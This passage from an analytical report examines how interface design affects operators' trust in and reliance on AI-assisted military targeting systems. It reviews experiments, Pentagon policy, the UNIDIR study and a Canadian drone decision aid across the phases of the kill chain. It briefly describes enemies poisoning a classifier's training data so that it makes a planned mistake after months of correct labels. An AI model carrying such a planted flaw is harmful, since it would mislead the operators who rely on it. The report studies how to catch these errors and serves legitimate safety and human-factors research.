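An interface mainly affects the second step, because it determines which outcomes and cues reach the operator. A screen could show the recognition software's test results for desert and town separately, so the analyst knows more about the software's accuracy. It could outline the wheels that the software matched, to help her understand the process. It could also turn the label grey when the truck enters a town, to show one of the software's limits.

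The interface also affects the fourth step. Putting the radar image next to the video might cut the time for a check from thirty seconds to three. An abort button that works while the weapon is in flight lets the analyst act on doubts that arise after launch. None of these features changes how often the software is right.

Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems*, express part of this in mathematics, using civilian systems such as power grids:

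dx/dt = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

Here x is the state of the system, u is the control input and y is what the operator sees. A and B describe how the system behaves, and the interface designer chooses only C. In one example, an operator has to keep a robot above a minimum speed as it moves along a line. If the screen shows the robot's position, she can work out its speed from how the position changes. If it shows only acceleration, she can't, because she doesn't know the robot's starting speed. The robot moves the same way with either screen.

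Vinod and colleagues also require the screen to show more information when the user's trust is low and allow it to show less when trust is high. In their robot example, when trust is at its lowest level, the screen must also show which way the robot's camera is pointing. Varying information with trust in this way would be dangerous for a weapon, because an operator who trusted the machine too much would get the least information to help her discover her mistake. Vinod and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the automation works correctly.

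### Nine components

A component of trust is performance-dependent if its justification changes only when the machine works better or worse. It is perception-dependent if it changes with what the operator sees, understands, believes or can control. Some components are mixed.

| Component | Type | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Actual reliability | Performance-dependent | Better sensors, training data, software or maintenance |
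| Robustness to new conditions | Performance-dependent | Developing the system with more kinds of terrain, weather and decoys |
| Security | Performance-dependent | Better protection of sensors, networks and training data |
| Perceived reliability | Perception-dependent | Test results for each condition, news of how earlier labels turned out, one memorable mistake |
| Understanding | Perception-dependent | Training, explanations, practice with failures |
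| Predictability | Mixed | More consistent behaviour; a display of what the machine will do next |
| Perceived purpose | Perception-dependent | A clear statement of the tasks and places the designers had in mind |
| Sense of control | Mixed | A working link and enough time to intervene; controls that the operator can find and has practised using |
| Prior disposition | Perception-dependent | Long experience and choice of personnel, but hardly the interface |

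The first three can change without the operator noticing. Hou, Ho and Dunwoody (2021), in *IMPACTS*, describe attacks in which an enemy makes small changes to a classifier's training data. The analyst might see months of correct labels before the software makes the mistake the enemy planned. Her experience would give her good reason to perceive the software as highly reliable, even though its security was poor.

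Understanding depends on perception, but the machine's design limits how much an analyst can understand. She can follow a short list of rules about length and wheel spacing. But a neural network may combine too many numbers for her to follow, even if the screen displayed them all, so an explanation of it has to simplify.

An interface can change only part of predictability, which depends on both how consistently the machine behaves and whether the operator knows what it will do. Suppose a drone always turns for home when its fuel falls to 20%. A new operator may mistake the turn for a malfunction if it happens while the drone is tracking a target. A fuel warning would fix that, but no display could make a drone predictable if it sometimes turned back at 20% and sometimes at 40% for no reason anyone could find.

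Control is mixed for a similar reason. An operator needs a working abort button and needs to know about it, but a button that isn't connected to anything could still give her a strong sense of control.

An interface can't do much to change someone's disposition, but it can make that disposition matter less. According to *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, general beliefs about machines matter most when people know little about a particular machine, and less as they learn about it. One such belief is all-or-none thinking, the idea that people should abandon a machine once it makes an error. A screen that on the first day showed the software's expected error rate might make an analyst with this belief less likely to give up on the software at the first wrong label. This is a hypothesis, since the paper proposes a theory for others to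 test.

### How a display can improve results when the machine stays the same

Suppose, using invented figures, that the software labels 500 vehicles in the desert, where it is right 95% of the time, and 500 in a town, where it is right 60% of the time. Working alone, the analyst would be right 80% of the time in either place. If she doesn't know that the software's accuracy differs and accepts every label, she gets 475 + 300 = 775 vehicles right. If the screen warns her about the town, and she accepts only the desert labels and identifies the town vehicles herself, she gets 475 + 400 = 875 right, even though the software is no more accurate than before.

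The display therefore made the person and the machine more accurate together. The division between performance and perception still holds, but people have to be clear about what they are trusting. An officer should still give the software's label for a vehicle in the town 60% confidence, but can give the analyst's own identification 80%. Tate's definition of trustworthiness includes the people who use a system, so by that definition the warning made the whole system more trustworthy.

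The gain depends on the analyst's time and skill. If she can examine only 200 of the vehicles in the town, the total is 815. If she is no better than the software at identifying vehicles in the town, the warning does not improve her accuracy, though it might prompt her to ask for another sensor.

Even a display that always showed the analyst whether to choose her answer or the software's couldn't correct the cases where both are wrong. If her mistakes are independent of the software's, both will be wrong on 8% of the vehicles in the town, or 40 of the 500. Correcting those would take a better sensor, better software or a better analyst.

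Other displays change trust without any such gain. Suppose designers add a green tick beside every label because users found the old screen unconvincing. An analyst who used to check the town vehicles herself might then stop checking them. The total would fall from 875 to 775, but designers who measured only her trust would consider the tick a success.

### The IMPACTS model

Hou, Ho and Dunwoody work for the Canadian defence research agency and the Royal Canadian Air Force. They propose seven characteristics that a machine needs in order to gain and keep its user's trust: intention, measurability, performance, adaptivity, communication, transparency and security (IMPACTS).

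The performance and security components of trust depend mostly on how the machine actually performs. Hou and colleagues define performance as working reliably and as intended, with few errors and predictable behavior. They define security as protection against accidents and attacks, but they also want designers to explain that protection to users. They cite an argument that such explanations should focus on how the user is protected, because too much technical detail could reduce trust. Such an explanation changes only the user's perception of security, and it would sound just as good if the protection didn't work.

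Measurability, communication and transparency are mostly perception-dependent. A machine is measurable if people can observe what it does and analyse its patterns of behaviour. Communication means exchanging information in both directions, at the right time and in a usable form. Transparency means showing the machine's goals, reasoning and expected results. All three may require new software, but a machine with excellent software for these purposes could still often pick the wrong target.

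Intention and adaptivity depend partly on the interface and partly on the machine itself. Intention requires the machine to support what the operator is trying to do, and the operator to be able to see that it does. Hou and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 Max accidents as an example of a machine attempting one action while the human wants another. An adaptive machine changes its behaviour as the operator, the system or the surroundings change. After losing someone's trust, it might run a more accurate algorithm, adjust its detection threshold, or communicate more often and in more detail.

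Among these responses to lost trust, making the algorithm more accurate gives the operator a better reason to trust the machine. More frequent messages could restore her trust even if the software has become less accurate. Hou and colleagues list overtrust among the problems a machine should help address, but they present the model mainly as a way to build trust. A designer who uses it therefore needs a separate check on whether more trust would be justified.

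### A decision aid for drone crews

Hou and colleagues used IMPACTS to design the Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement, a decision aid for the crews of armed drones. In a few earlier Canadian trials, crews lost situational awareness while engaging a target, and their missions failed.

In the aid's main scenario, a crew watches a person of interest and seeks permission to attack. The process has ten steps and can take minutes or hours. The crew completes an identification checklist and asks an outside authority for permission to use force. They estimate the collateral damage while they plan the attack, then ask for a second permission to release the weapon. If necessary, they mark the target with a laser before firing. They have to keep the target in sight throughout.

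The aid covers the end of the kill chain's fix phase and most of the target and engage phases. It starts after the crew have detected and located a possible target and ends before damage assessment.

Each user gets a different view. Everyone can see a shared board showing which steps are complete. Crew members can open the checklists behind it and request actions from one another. The crew commander submits requests for permission to the outside authority, which grants them or returns them with the inadequate items flagged. A fifth view lets experimenters record events such as the crew losing sight of the target.

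Software agents behind these screens look up the relevant rules of engagement, check the expected collateral damage, and change the checklists if the mission changes, for example because friendly troops have come under attack. If a strike would break the programmed rules, the aid does not launch the weapon and instead sends the outside authority a suggested alternative, such as a non-lethal response.

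The shared board changes perception, while the lock on the weapon keeps the crew from firing without permission, even if they have misunderstood which step they are on. But the lock will still open if the crew have mistaken a water tanker for a launcher and everyone has approved the checklist. Hou and colleagues also describe the automatic refusal as protection against cyberattacks, but it would offer little protection if an attacker falsified the data behind the damage estimate.

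The field test took place in Australia in November 2018, during a three-week exercise called Autonomous Warrior. Engineers had built the aid into a larger allied system for controlling several uncrewed vehicles. Seven military experts watched an experienced operator direct live and simulated vehicles in three scenarios. They then took turns operating the system in a simulation in which intruders attacked a site. They rated the system from 1 to 7 on seven aspects of trust, including reliability, predictability and security.

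The experts were enthusiastic about the aid, and four of the seven named it among the system's three greatest strengths. One comment was that it "doesn't let you inadvertently engage before you have permission", and another was that it was the most trustworthy part of the system.

This feedback is useful for judging whether the screens were clear, but it is weak evidence that the aid calibrates trust. The exercise was too complex for researchers to assess each technology separately, so the trust ratings applied to the larger system. Hou and colleagues report no comparison with operators who lacked the aid and no count of wrong engagements. The sample was also very small. Even if the seven people were a random sample of operators, four out of seven would be compatible with a true share between about 18% and 90%.

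Even with a larger sample, expert approval would not show whether operators' trust in the aid was well calibrated, because those who trust it too much would probably praise it just as warmly. To tell the difference, researchers would have to give operators some wrong damage estimates and see who noticed. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise tested the IMPACTS model only indirectly and call for direct trials.

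### What the Pentagon requires of interfaces

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Its best-known requirements for interfaces come from the 2012 version, quoted in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). For both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the interface had to be readily understandable to trained operators, give traceable feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

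That wording is at least one version out of date. The Pentagon made only administrative changes to *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) in 2017, but it issued a new version in January 2023, which was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Designers should check the 2012 requirements against the latest text before treating them as current.

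The 2012 requirements covered status and control, but a screen could meet them without showing how accurate the weapon is. For example, it could show that the weapon is on, searching and working properly, and let the operator switch it off, but not show that nobody has tested the weapon in towns.

The requirements also applied only to weapons. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the AI-enabled kill chain, including the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets, as a weapon system. Without that change, a decision-support system like Maven may fall outside the directive's interface rules, even though its screens could influence which targets an officer attacks.

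### What the UNIDIR study adds

Puscas, who interviewed experts in interface design and human-machine interaction, identifies three properties that an interface should support. The operator should be able to monitor the system's status (observability), understand how it behaves (predictability) and influence it (directability). The 2012 directive covered observability by requiring status feedback, and directability through its procedures for switching functions on and off. It did not separately require the interface to show what the weapon would do next.

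Puscas also warns that people may take "readily understandable" to mean simple. A screen with fewer numbers may only hide complexity that the operator will still have to deal with when something goes wrong. In studies of reconnaissance drones, operators wanted to "fly the camera", that is, to point it where the mission required and leave the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw to the software. This kind of simplification removes unnecessary work while still letting operators decide where to point the camera.

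Some problems mostly can't be solved through the interface. People become less alert when they watch a reliable machine for hours. Puscas describes ways to keep them involved, such as having them search for particular objects, explore anomalies or respond to prompts to check the system. But Mica Endsley, one of the experts she interviewed, said the answer is to give operators meaningful tasks. Training has limits too, because a system that continues to learn may behave differently in combat from the version the crew trained on.

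Explanations can also make matters worse, according to Puscas. They can reinforce a mistaken idea of how the system works, persuade someone who ought to check further, or take up time that a crew in combat doesn't have. She gives the example of a screen that reports an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target. The operator still has to decide whether that is enough to attack and work out what the other 13% means.

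The officer can answer the first question only if she knows the threshold for the decision. In the launcher example, 87% is far more than she needs to take another look and too little to attack. That comparison is valid only if about 87 of every 100 vehicles with that score are launchers.

The other 13% matters because the harm from a mistake depends on what the vehicle is if it isn't a launcher. It might be a wreck or a school bus. A screen that named the most likely alternative could help the officer more than a more precise percentage would. Puscas reports that information about uncertainty has improved people's performance in some studies, including when they had to take over from a machine. Her example is therefore a good argument against showing only a number, but not against showing uncertainty.

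### What operators need in each phase

The priorities in this table are based on each phase's tasks and typical errors, not on an experiment that ranked interface functions.

| Phase | Most important interface function | Error it could help prevent | What it couldn't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Show which areas and unflagged objects nobody has checked | Taking the software's silence as proof that nothing is there | A camera that can't see through trees |
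| Fix | Trace each piece of evidence to its original sensor, and show evidence against the label | Counting one drone's video as three separate reports | Software that confuses pipe lorries with launchers |
| Track | Mark moments when the software may have switched vehicles | Following the wrong truck out of an underpass | A gap in sensor coverage |
| Target | Show missing or outdated checks, and options that the software didn't recommend | Approving a strike on the basis of yesterday's damage estimate | An incomplete no-strike list |
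| Engage | Show what the weapon will do next and how long the operator has to stop it | Noticing a mistake but reacting too late | A weapon that nobody can call off |
| Assess | Show the original label beside the new images, and allow "unknown" as an answer | Recording a burnt-out tanker as a destroyed launcher | The lack of any view of the site |

In the find phase, the screen could regularly show the analyst a few unflagged vehicles to examine. She would learn something about how many launchers the software misses, and she would have the kind of active search task that Puscas describes as a way to stay alert.

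The analyst has less attention to spare in the fix phase, because the truck may soon be out of sight. She needs the infrared image and the radar return in one place, with their sources marked. If there is time, the interface could also prompt her to identify the truck before it shows the software's label, which would make her answer a more independent check on the label. This order might take her several seconds longer when the label is correct.

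A shared board like the Canadian aid's is most useful in the target phase, because several people contribute to the decision and each may assume that someone else has done a check. The board needs to mark each check as complete and show when it was done. If the staff estimated the damage to nearby buildings at night, an officer approving a strike at noon needs to see the time of the estimate, because the street may now be full of people.

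In the engage phase, the operator needs to notice a problem, decide what to do and get an order to the weapon while it can still be diverted. Suppose a weapon flies for 30 seconds and can't be diverted in the last six. At 15 seconds, a new image shows children beside the truck. The operator takes five seconds to notice them and four to decide, and the order takes two to reach the weapon. It arrives at 26 seconds, two seconds too late. An alert that cut the time to notice from five seconds to two would get the order there at 23 seconds, with one second to spare. If the image had arrived at 20 seconds, the order would have been too late even with the alert, and only a weapon that could be diverted later would have helped.

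Some weapons may leave the operator no role at this point. According to the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", as NDTV reports. The important interface would then be the one a commander uses before launch. It would have to show the limits on area, time and type of target, and what the weapon would do if it met something outside them. Puscas lists limits on the weapon, limits on where people use it, and interaction during use as separate forms of control.

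In the assess phase, staff can record what each target turned out to be. The interface can then show the next analyst how well the software has performed in towns during this war, as well as in tests before it. The form for these records needs to accept "unknown" as an answer, because staff who have to choose between "launcher" and "not a launcher" may guess, and their guesses would then count as evidence about the software.

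## How well do particular displays work?

Researchers have tested only a few of the interface functions an attack seems to need, mostly ones that show how reliable a machine is or explain its advice. Many of the experiments are ten or twenty years old and used simple simulated aids, but they are still useful because they distinguish a display's effects on people's trust, their reliance and the accuracy of their decisions. A display can easily change one of these without changing the others.

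### An aid that checks for friendly soldiers

In *Combat Identification (15au)*, Bryant (2009) summarises three Canadian experiments on an aid that helps infantry identify friendly soldiers. A device on a soldier's rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target could be hostile, neutral, or a friendly soldier whose transponder has failed, which is the same ambiguity the Patriot crew faced when it shot down the Tornado.

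Wang, Jamieson and Hollands published the first experiment in 2009 as *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system*. They had 24 participants decide whether to shoot at figures in a simulation, with an aid that was more reliable in some rounds than in others. The half who knew how reliable the aid was adjusted their reliance more appropriately than the others, who had difficulty estimating its reliability.

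The researchers measured reliance with signal detection theory, which separates two things that a simple count of errors mixes together. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell enemies from friends. Response bias is how readily they shoot. An aid's answer should change how readily a soldier shoots, and researchers can calculate by how much. Let p be the probability that an "unknown" target is an enemy, and let B and C be the benefit of a right decision to shoot and the cost of a wrong one, as in the earlier threshold formula. Let L be how many times more likely the soldier's view of the target would be if it were an enemy than if it were a friend. Shooting is worthwhile when

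L > (1 − p)/p × C/B

A soldier who shoots on weaker evidence than this relies on the aid too much, and one who demands stronger evidence relies on it too little.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 "unknown" targets are enemies and 40 are friends, but the soldier thinks that 80 are enemies. Suppose also that B and C are equal, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic simple. The soldier should shoot when L is above 0.67, but his mistaken belief lowers the threshold to 0.25, so he will shoot at some figures that look almost four times more like a friend than an enemy. If he could correctly identify 84% of targets without the aid, he will shoot about 15 of the 40 friends and 57 of the 60 enemies. If he knew the true share of enemies among "unknown" targets, he would shoot about 9 friends and 53 enemies.

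In this experiment, participants who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it. However, their beliefs about its reliability were not closely related to how much they relied on it. Bryant concludes that trust is an intermediary between belief and reliance. That is plausible, but correlations among 24 people can't establish which of the three causes the others.

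Another experiment varied how the soldier activated the aid and the form of its answer. These features influenced trust but generally did not change reliance. A manufacturer who tested only trust could therefore have chosen the version soldiers trusted more without improving their decisions about whether to shoot.

### Showing reliability on the sight

Telling people an aid's reliability before a mission is simple, but that reliability may change during the mission. In *Beyond Identity* (2011), Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested ways to show reliability at the moment of decision. They compared a pie chart with a mesh pattern that broke up as reliability fell. They also compared two layouts, one that combined the target's identity and the aid's reliability in a single image and one that showed them separately.

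Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when identity and reliability appeared together. The mesh made them better at telling enemies from friends (sensitivity). When other participants briefly viewed still scenes, however, the mesh helped only at lower levels of reliability.

Combining the information probably helps because a soldier can't read the answer without also seeing how reliable it is. For the analyst following the truck, this suggests a label that fades when the software is less reliable, instead of a solid label with a percentage in the corner. But the researchers set the aid's reliability in the simulation, so the display always showed it correctly, an advantage that a real sight would not have.

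### Which percentage to show

A detector has several reliability figures, and some are more useful to an operator than others. Du, Huang and Yang (2020), in *Not All Information Is Equal*, gave 60 participants a simulated surveillance task in which they had to steer a cursor and look for threats at the same time, with help from an imperfect detector. Participants saw one of three kinds of information:

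- the detector's overall likelihood of being right
- its predictive values, meaning how often an alert is right and how often silence is right
- its hit and correct rejection rates, meaning how often it flags a real threat and how often it stays silent when there is none

People who saw the overall likelihood or the predictive values relied on the detector more appropriately and scored higher than those who saw the hit and correct rejection rates. The researchers recommend against showing those rates directly.

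The earlier launcher example shows why the rates are hard to use. Both of the detector's rates were 95%, but only 28% of its alerts were correct. To get that 28% from the rates, an analyst would need to know how many launchers to expect, whereas a predictive value gives it to her directly.

The overall figure is also 95% in that example and can be just as misleading. Before using Du, Huang and Yang's result to justify an overall figure, a designer should check how common the targets will be.

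Predictive values also have a drawback, which is that they change from place to place. If 200 of the 1,000 objects were launchers instead of 20, about 83% of the same detector's alerts would be right. A screen that kept showing 28% after the analyst moved to that sector would make her distrust good alerts. Showing 83% in the first sector would be far more dangerous, because she would trust alerts that are mostly wrong. Somebody therefore has to estimate how many launchers each sector contains, even though the enemy is trying to prevent that.

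### When the reliability figure is wrong

Researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory and several partner institutions tested what happens when a display gives incorrect information about reliability. They put 28 pairs of volunteers, recruited at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in a simulated command post. In each pair, one player handled intelligence reports on where targets were, and the other sent units to capture them. The reports came from two sources, one right 90% of the time and the other 10%. Each pair played with three versions of the display.

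| What the display showed about the sources | Average time to capture a target |
|---|---|
| Their true accuracy | 11.2 seconds |
| Nothing | 13.2 seconds |
| Their accuracy figures swapped | 17.0 seconds |

Captures were significantly slower with the swapped figures than with either of the other displays. The advantage of true figures over none was smaller and not statistically significant. Players could apparently work out some of the sources' accuracy without help, but false figures misled them. They also reported understanding the situation less well with the swapped figures than with the true ones.

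A real display is unlikely to swap two sources completely, but a software update or a new kind of decoy could easily make its figures out of date. The display should therefore show the date and conditions of the test next to the figures.

### More information without better decisions

The same researchers tested whether people benefit from more reports. In an experiment with 24 civilian employees of the Army laboratory, each participant worked alone and received one, five or nine reports about each target. Every report was relevant. Half gave the right map square, and the rest were off by one square. A participant who read that a target was at C7 and then at C9 could deduce that it was at C8.

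Participants took an average of 19.1 seconds to capture a target with one report and 21.1 seconds with five or nine, a difference that was not statistically significant. A computer program that combined the reports perfectly was much faster when it had more of them. So the extra reports contained useful information, but people under time pressure couldn't use it.

In the two-player experiment, the half of the pairs who could see all of each other's information captured targets no faster than the other pairs. They also rated their awareness of the situation lower (3.04 against 3.32 on a four-point scale) and trusted their partners less (3.42 against 3.76). Although the experiment measured trust in a person rather than a machine, it is a useful warning for designers who equate transparency with showing everything to everyone.

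A designer could have software combine the reports and show the operator only "C8". She would then get an answer instead of evidence, which would bring the same risks that answers did in the experiments on decision aids. A compromise would be to show "C8" with the two reports it was deduced from. She could check that deduction in a couple of seconds, whereas checking nine separate reports would take too long.

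### Explanations that excuse mistakes

Explaining why a machine makes mistakes can increase people's trust in it even when it is unreliable. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003), students used an automated aid to judge whether photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, contained a camouflaged soldier. They considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable aid. Students who learned why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, including when that trust was unwarranted.

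This result is more than 20 years old and the aid was primitive by today's standards, but the mechanism still seems plausible. An explanation can make an error look like an understandable exception. Suppose the analyst learns that the recognition software sometimes mistakes the shadow of a crane for a launcher. She will reject more of the software's wrong labels if she uses this to look for cranes, but accept more of them if she only feels reassured that the mistakes have a sensible cause. The same explanation could have either effect, so testers can't judge it by reading it or by asking whether users liked it.

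The explanations in "Black Box Warfare", which made Israeli personnel less averse to a targeting system, need the same test.

### Showing plans, reasons and uncertainty

*Intelligent agent transparency in human–agent teaming for multi-UxV management* (Mercado et al., 2016) reports a more encouraging result. Participants directed several kinds of uncrewed vehicles on simulated missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered another as a backup. The recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because the agent lacked outside information, such as new intelligence or the commander's intent.

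The researchers compared three levels of transparency. At the lowest, the screen showed the agent's plans. The next level added the agent's reasons, and the highest added the outcomes it predicted and how uncertain it was. Participants made better decisions and trusted the agent more as transparency increased, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload.

The agent was equally accurate at every level, so the higher trust did not reflect better performance. The trust may still have been justified, because participants who could see the agent's reasons were better able to notice when its recommendation conflicted with information the agent lacked. The trust ratings alone couldn't have shown this, because they would also have risen if the reasons had merely sounded convincing, as in the camouflage experiment.

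Participants who doubted the first plan had an alternative on the same screen. This made the task easier than a real attack, in which an officer who doubts a strike may have to choose between approving it and letting the launcher escape. The study also predates agents that explain their reasoning in fluent prose, which may persuade people whether or not the reasoning is sound.

A machine can also predict how well it will do before it starts. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) tested this with a robot that moved through a simulated grid. Participants failed less often when the robot gave informed predictions than when it gave none, and they left it in control more when it predicted it would do better. They also trusted a robot that performed well more than one that performed randomly. A drone that warned it would probably lose a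 truck in a town could help an analyst decide when to take over the camera, if someone had checked its warnings against results.

### One unreliable drone among four

An operator who supervises several machines needs a separate level of trust in each. Laboratory studies had suggested that one unreliable component can lower people's trust in all the components, which researchers call the pull-down effect. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes how Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested this with thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired.

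Each pilot flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. They monitored four drones, reported any odd behaviour and chose one to strike a ground target. In four scenarios, one drone was unreliable, but the pilots' trust in the other three did not fall significantly. The pilots reported a higher workload for the unreliable drone, as the researchers had expected.

This is a good example of what Lee and See call specificity, but it doesn't show that the pull-down effect is absent among pilots. A simple before-and-after comparison of thirteen people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is large, about 0.85 standard deviations. Lyons stresses that the study was small and needs repeating. Also, the pilots' job was to look for faulty drones, which must have made it easier to judge each drone separately. An officer looking at a map on which software has merged the drones' reports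 might not know which drone had supplied a doubtful label.

The researchers gave each drone a different name and suggested that their capabilities differed, to help the pilots tell the drones apart. This had no significant effect on the pilots' trust, perhaps because the scenarios gave them little reason to use the information.

The pilots also reported less workload for drones they trusted more. Dolan takes this as a hint that trust could reduce the mental demands of unreliable technology. But a drone that works well is easier to trust and easier to supervise, so the drone's performance may entirely explain the relationship. Encouraging pilots to trust a faulty drone might reduce their workload only because they stop checking it.

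### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

Many designers now hope to reduce overreliance with a two-step workflow, in which the user records an answer before seeing the machine's suggestion and then makes a final decision. Some earlier civilian studies supported the idea. In one, veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI system less often when they had to answer first, and in another, by Buçinca and colleagues, the two-step workflow reduced overreliance more than explanations did.

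Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Not All Trust is the Same*. In their online experiment, 298 people imagined working in a university's student support office. They read data on 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of them. Some participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others gave their own answer first. About half of each group also saw an explanation that highlighted the three facts most consistent with the AI's prediction.

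Participants who gave their own answer first accepted significantly more of the wrong predictions. Their odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high, assuming the statistical model coded the two workflows in the usual way. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on their own answer were more open to the AI's suggestion. Explanations made no significant difference to overreliance.

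The effect of explanations on trust depended on the workflow. Among people who saw explanations, average trust was 3.34 out of 5 in the two-step workflow and 3.09 in the one-step workflow. Among people who didn't, it was about the same in both (3.20 and 3.25). An explanation tested in one workflow could therefore affect trust differently in the other.

Trust was also only weakly correlated with how often people agreed with the AI (a correlation of 0.25), accounting for about 6% of the variation in agreement.

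The experiment is weak evidence about officers in an operations centre, because participants were paid £3, a wrong answer harmed nobody, and each participant saw only four wrong predictions. But the experiment counts against assuming that asking for an answer first is a safe default, and therefore against relying on that step alone when an analyst identifies a truck.

Recording the first answer could still be useful if it is kept when the analyst later changes her mind. In the two-step group, people's first answers were right 67% of the time, and the AI was right 73% of the time. After seeing the AI's predictions, participants overall did no better than the AI alone. Suppose an operations centre had an analyst and a program with those success rates, and their mistakes were independent. They would agree on about 58% of cases, and 85% of those answers would be right. The centre could send the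 remaining 42% to another sensor instead of asking the analyst to choose between her answer and the program's.

### Can a display manufacture trust?

These experiments support a serious objection to making trust a goal of interface design. If a display makes officers trust a targeting system more without helping them recognise its mistakes, they will approve more of its wrong targets as well as more of its right ones. The camouflage experiment shows that an honest explanation can have this effect. CSET observes that American defence research has focused more on building trust into systems than on studying how people's trust works. A programme that aims to build trust could easily count a rise in trust as a success, which may make the problem worse.

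Designers can reply that they should score a display by how often people accept the machine's right outputs and reject its wrong ones. The table uses invented figures to apply this measure to 100 labels, of which 80 correctly identify launchers and 20 are wrong.

| | Plain label | Persuasive explanation | Evidence against the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
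| Wrong labels rejected | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| All correct decisions | 78 | 84 | 89 |
| Labels accepted, right or wrong | 70 | 88 | 75 |

A test that counted acceptances would favour the persuasive explanation. This explanation also raises the number of correct decisions from 78 to 84, although people accept 12 wrong labels instead of six. In signal detection terms, it makes people readier to accept labels but hardly changes their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell right labels from wrong ones. Showing evidence against the label improves that ability, so people accept fewer wrong labels and reject fewer right ones.

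Designers should count the two kinds of mistake separately, because the harm each one does depends on the phase. With the earlier values of 19 units of harm for a wrong attack and 1 for a missed launcher, the mistakes in the table add up to 130 units with the plain label, 232 with the persuasive explanation and 65 with the contrary evidence. In the find phase, following a wrong alert might do 1 unit of harm and missing a launcher 10. The totals are then 166, 52 and 83, which makes the persuasive explanation the best of the three.

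*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes how to apply signal detection to alerts. Researchers estimate how much evidence a person requires when the machine issues an alert and how much when it is silent. A large gap between the two means the person gives the machine a lot of weight. Comparing each requirement with its optimal value shows, separately for alerts and silence, whether that weight is too great.

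Scoring operators' decisions takes far more data than asking for ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 15% in the share of wrong labels that operators accept, testers would need about 120 wrong labels for each display. If the software is right 99% of the time, they would need about 12,000 labels per display to get that many wrong ones. Testers can save time by adding mistakes, but the software will then seem much worse to operators than the real one. People in the sensor-to-shooter experiment dealt better with wrong advice when the aid was wrong more often, so a test with many added mistakes could make a display look safer than it is.

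### Which phases have evidence

The camouflage and surveillance experiments concern the find phase, because participants had to notice something that might be there. The command-post experiments come closest to the fix phase, because the difficulty was locating a target from conflicting reports. The rifle experiments cover parts of both fix and engage, because identifying the target and shooting it were almost the same decision. They involve a soldier looking at a nearby figure, not an officer approving a strike from headquarters.

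There is less evidence for the target phase. Mercado and colleagues tested a choice between plans, and the fighter pilots chose which drone would attack. Neither experiment included a display of expected civilian harm or missing legal checks. For the engage phase, none of these experiments measured whether a clearer warning helped anyone call off a weapon in flight.

These studies provide almost no evidence about displays for the track and assess phases. Participants in the surveillance experiment did a "tracking" task, but it only involved keeping a cursor in place. None of the studies tested a display that warns of a possible switch between two trucks, or one that shows the original label beside pictures of the wreck.

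*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* describes a way to run such tests without a field exercise. The researchers feed a simulated battle into a military map display, vary how it shows the uncertainty of machine-recognised targets, and pause at decision points to assess what users understand. Testers could pause as two similar trucks leave an underpass and ask users which one is the launcher, or after a strike and ask what it destroyed.
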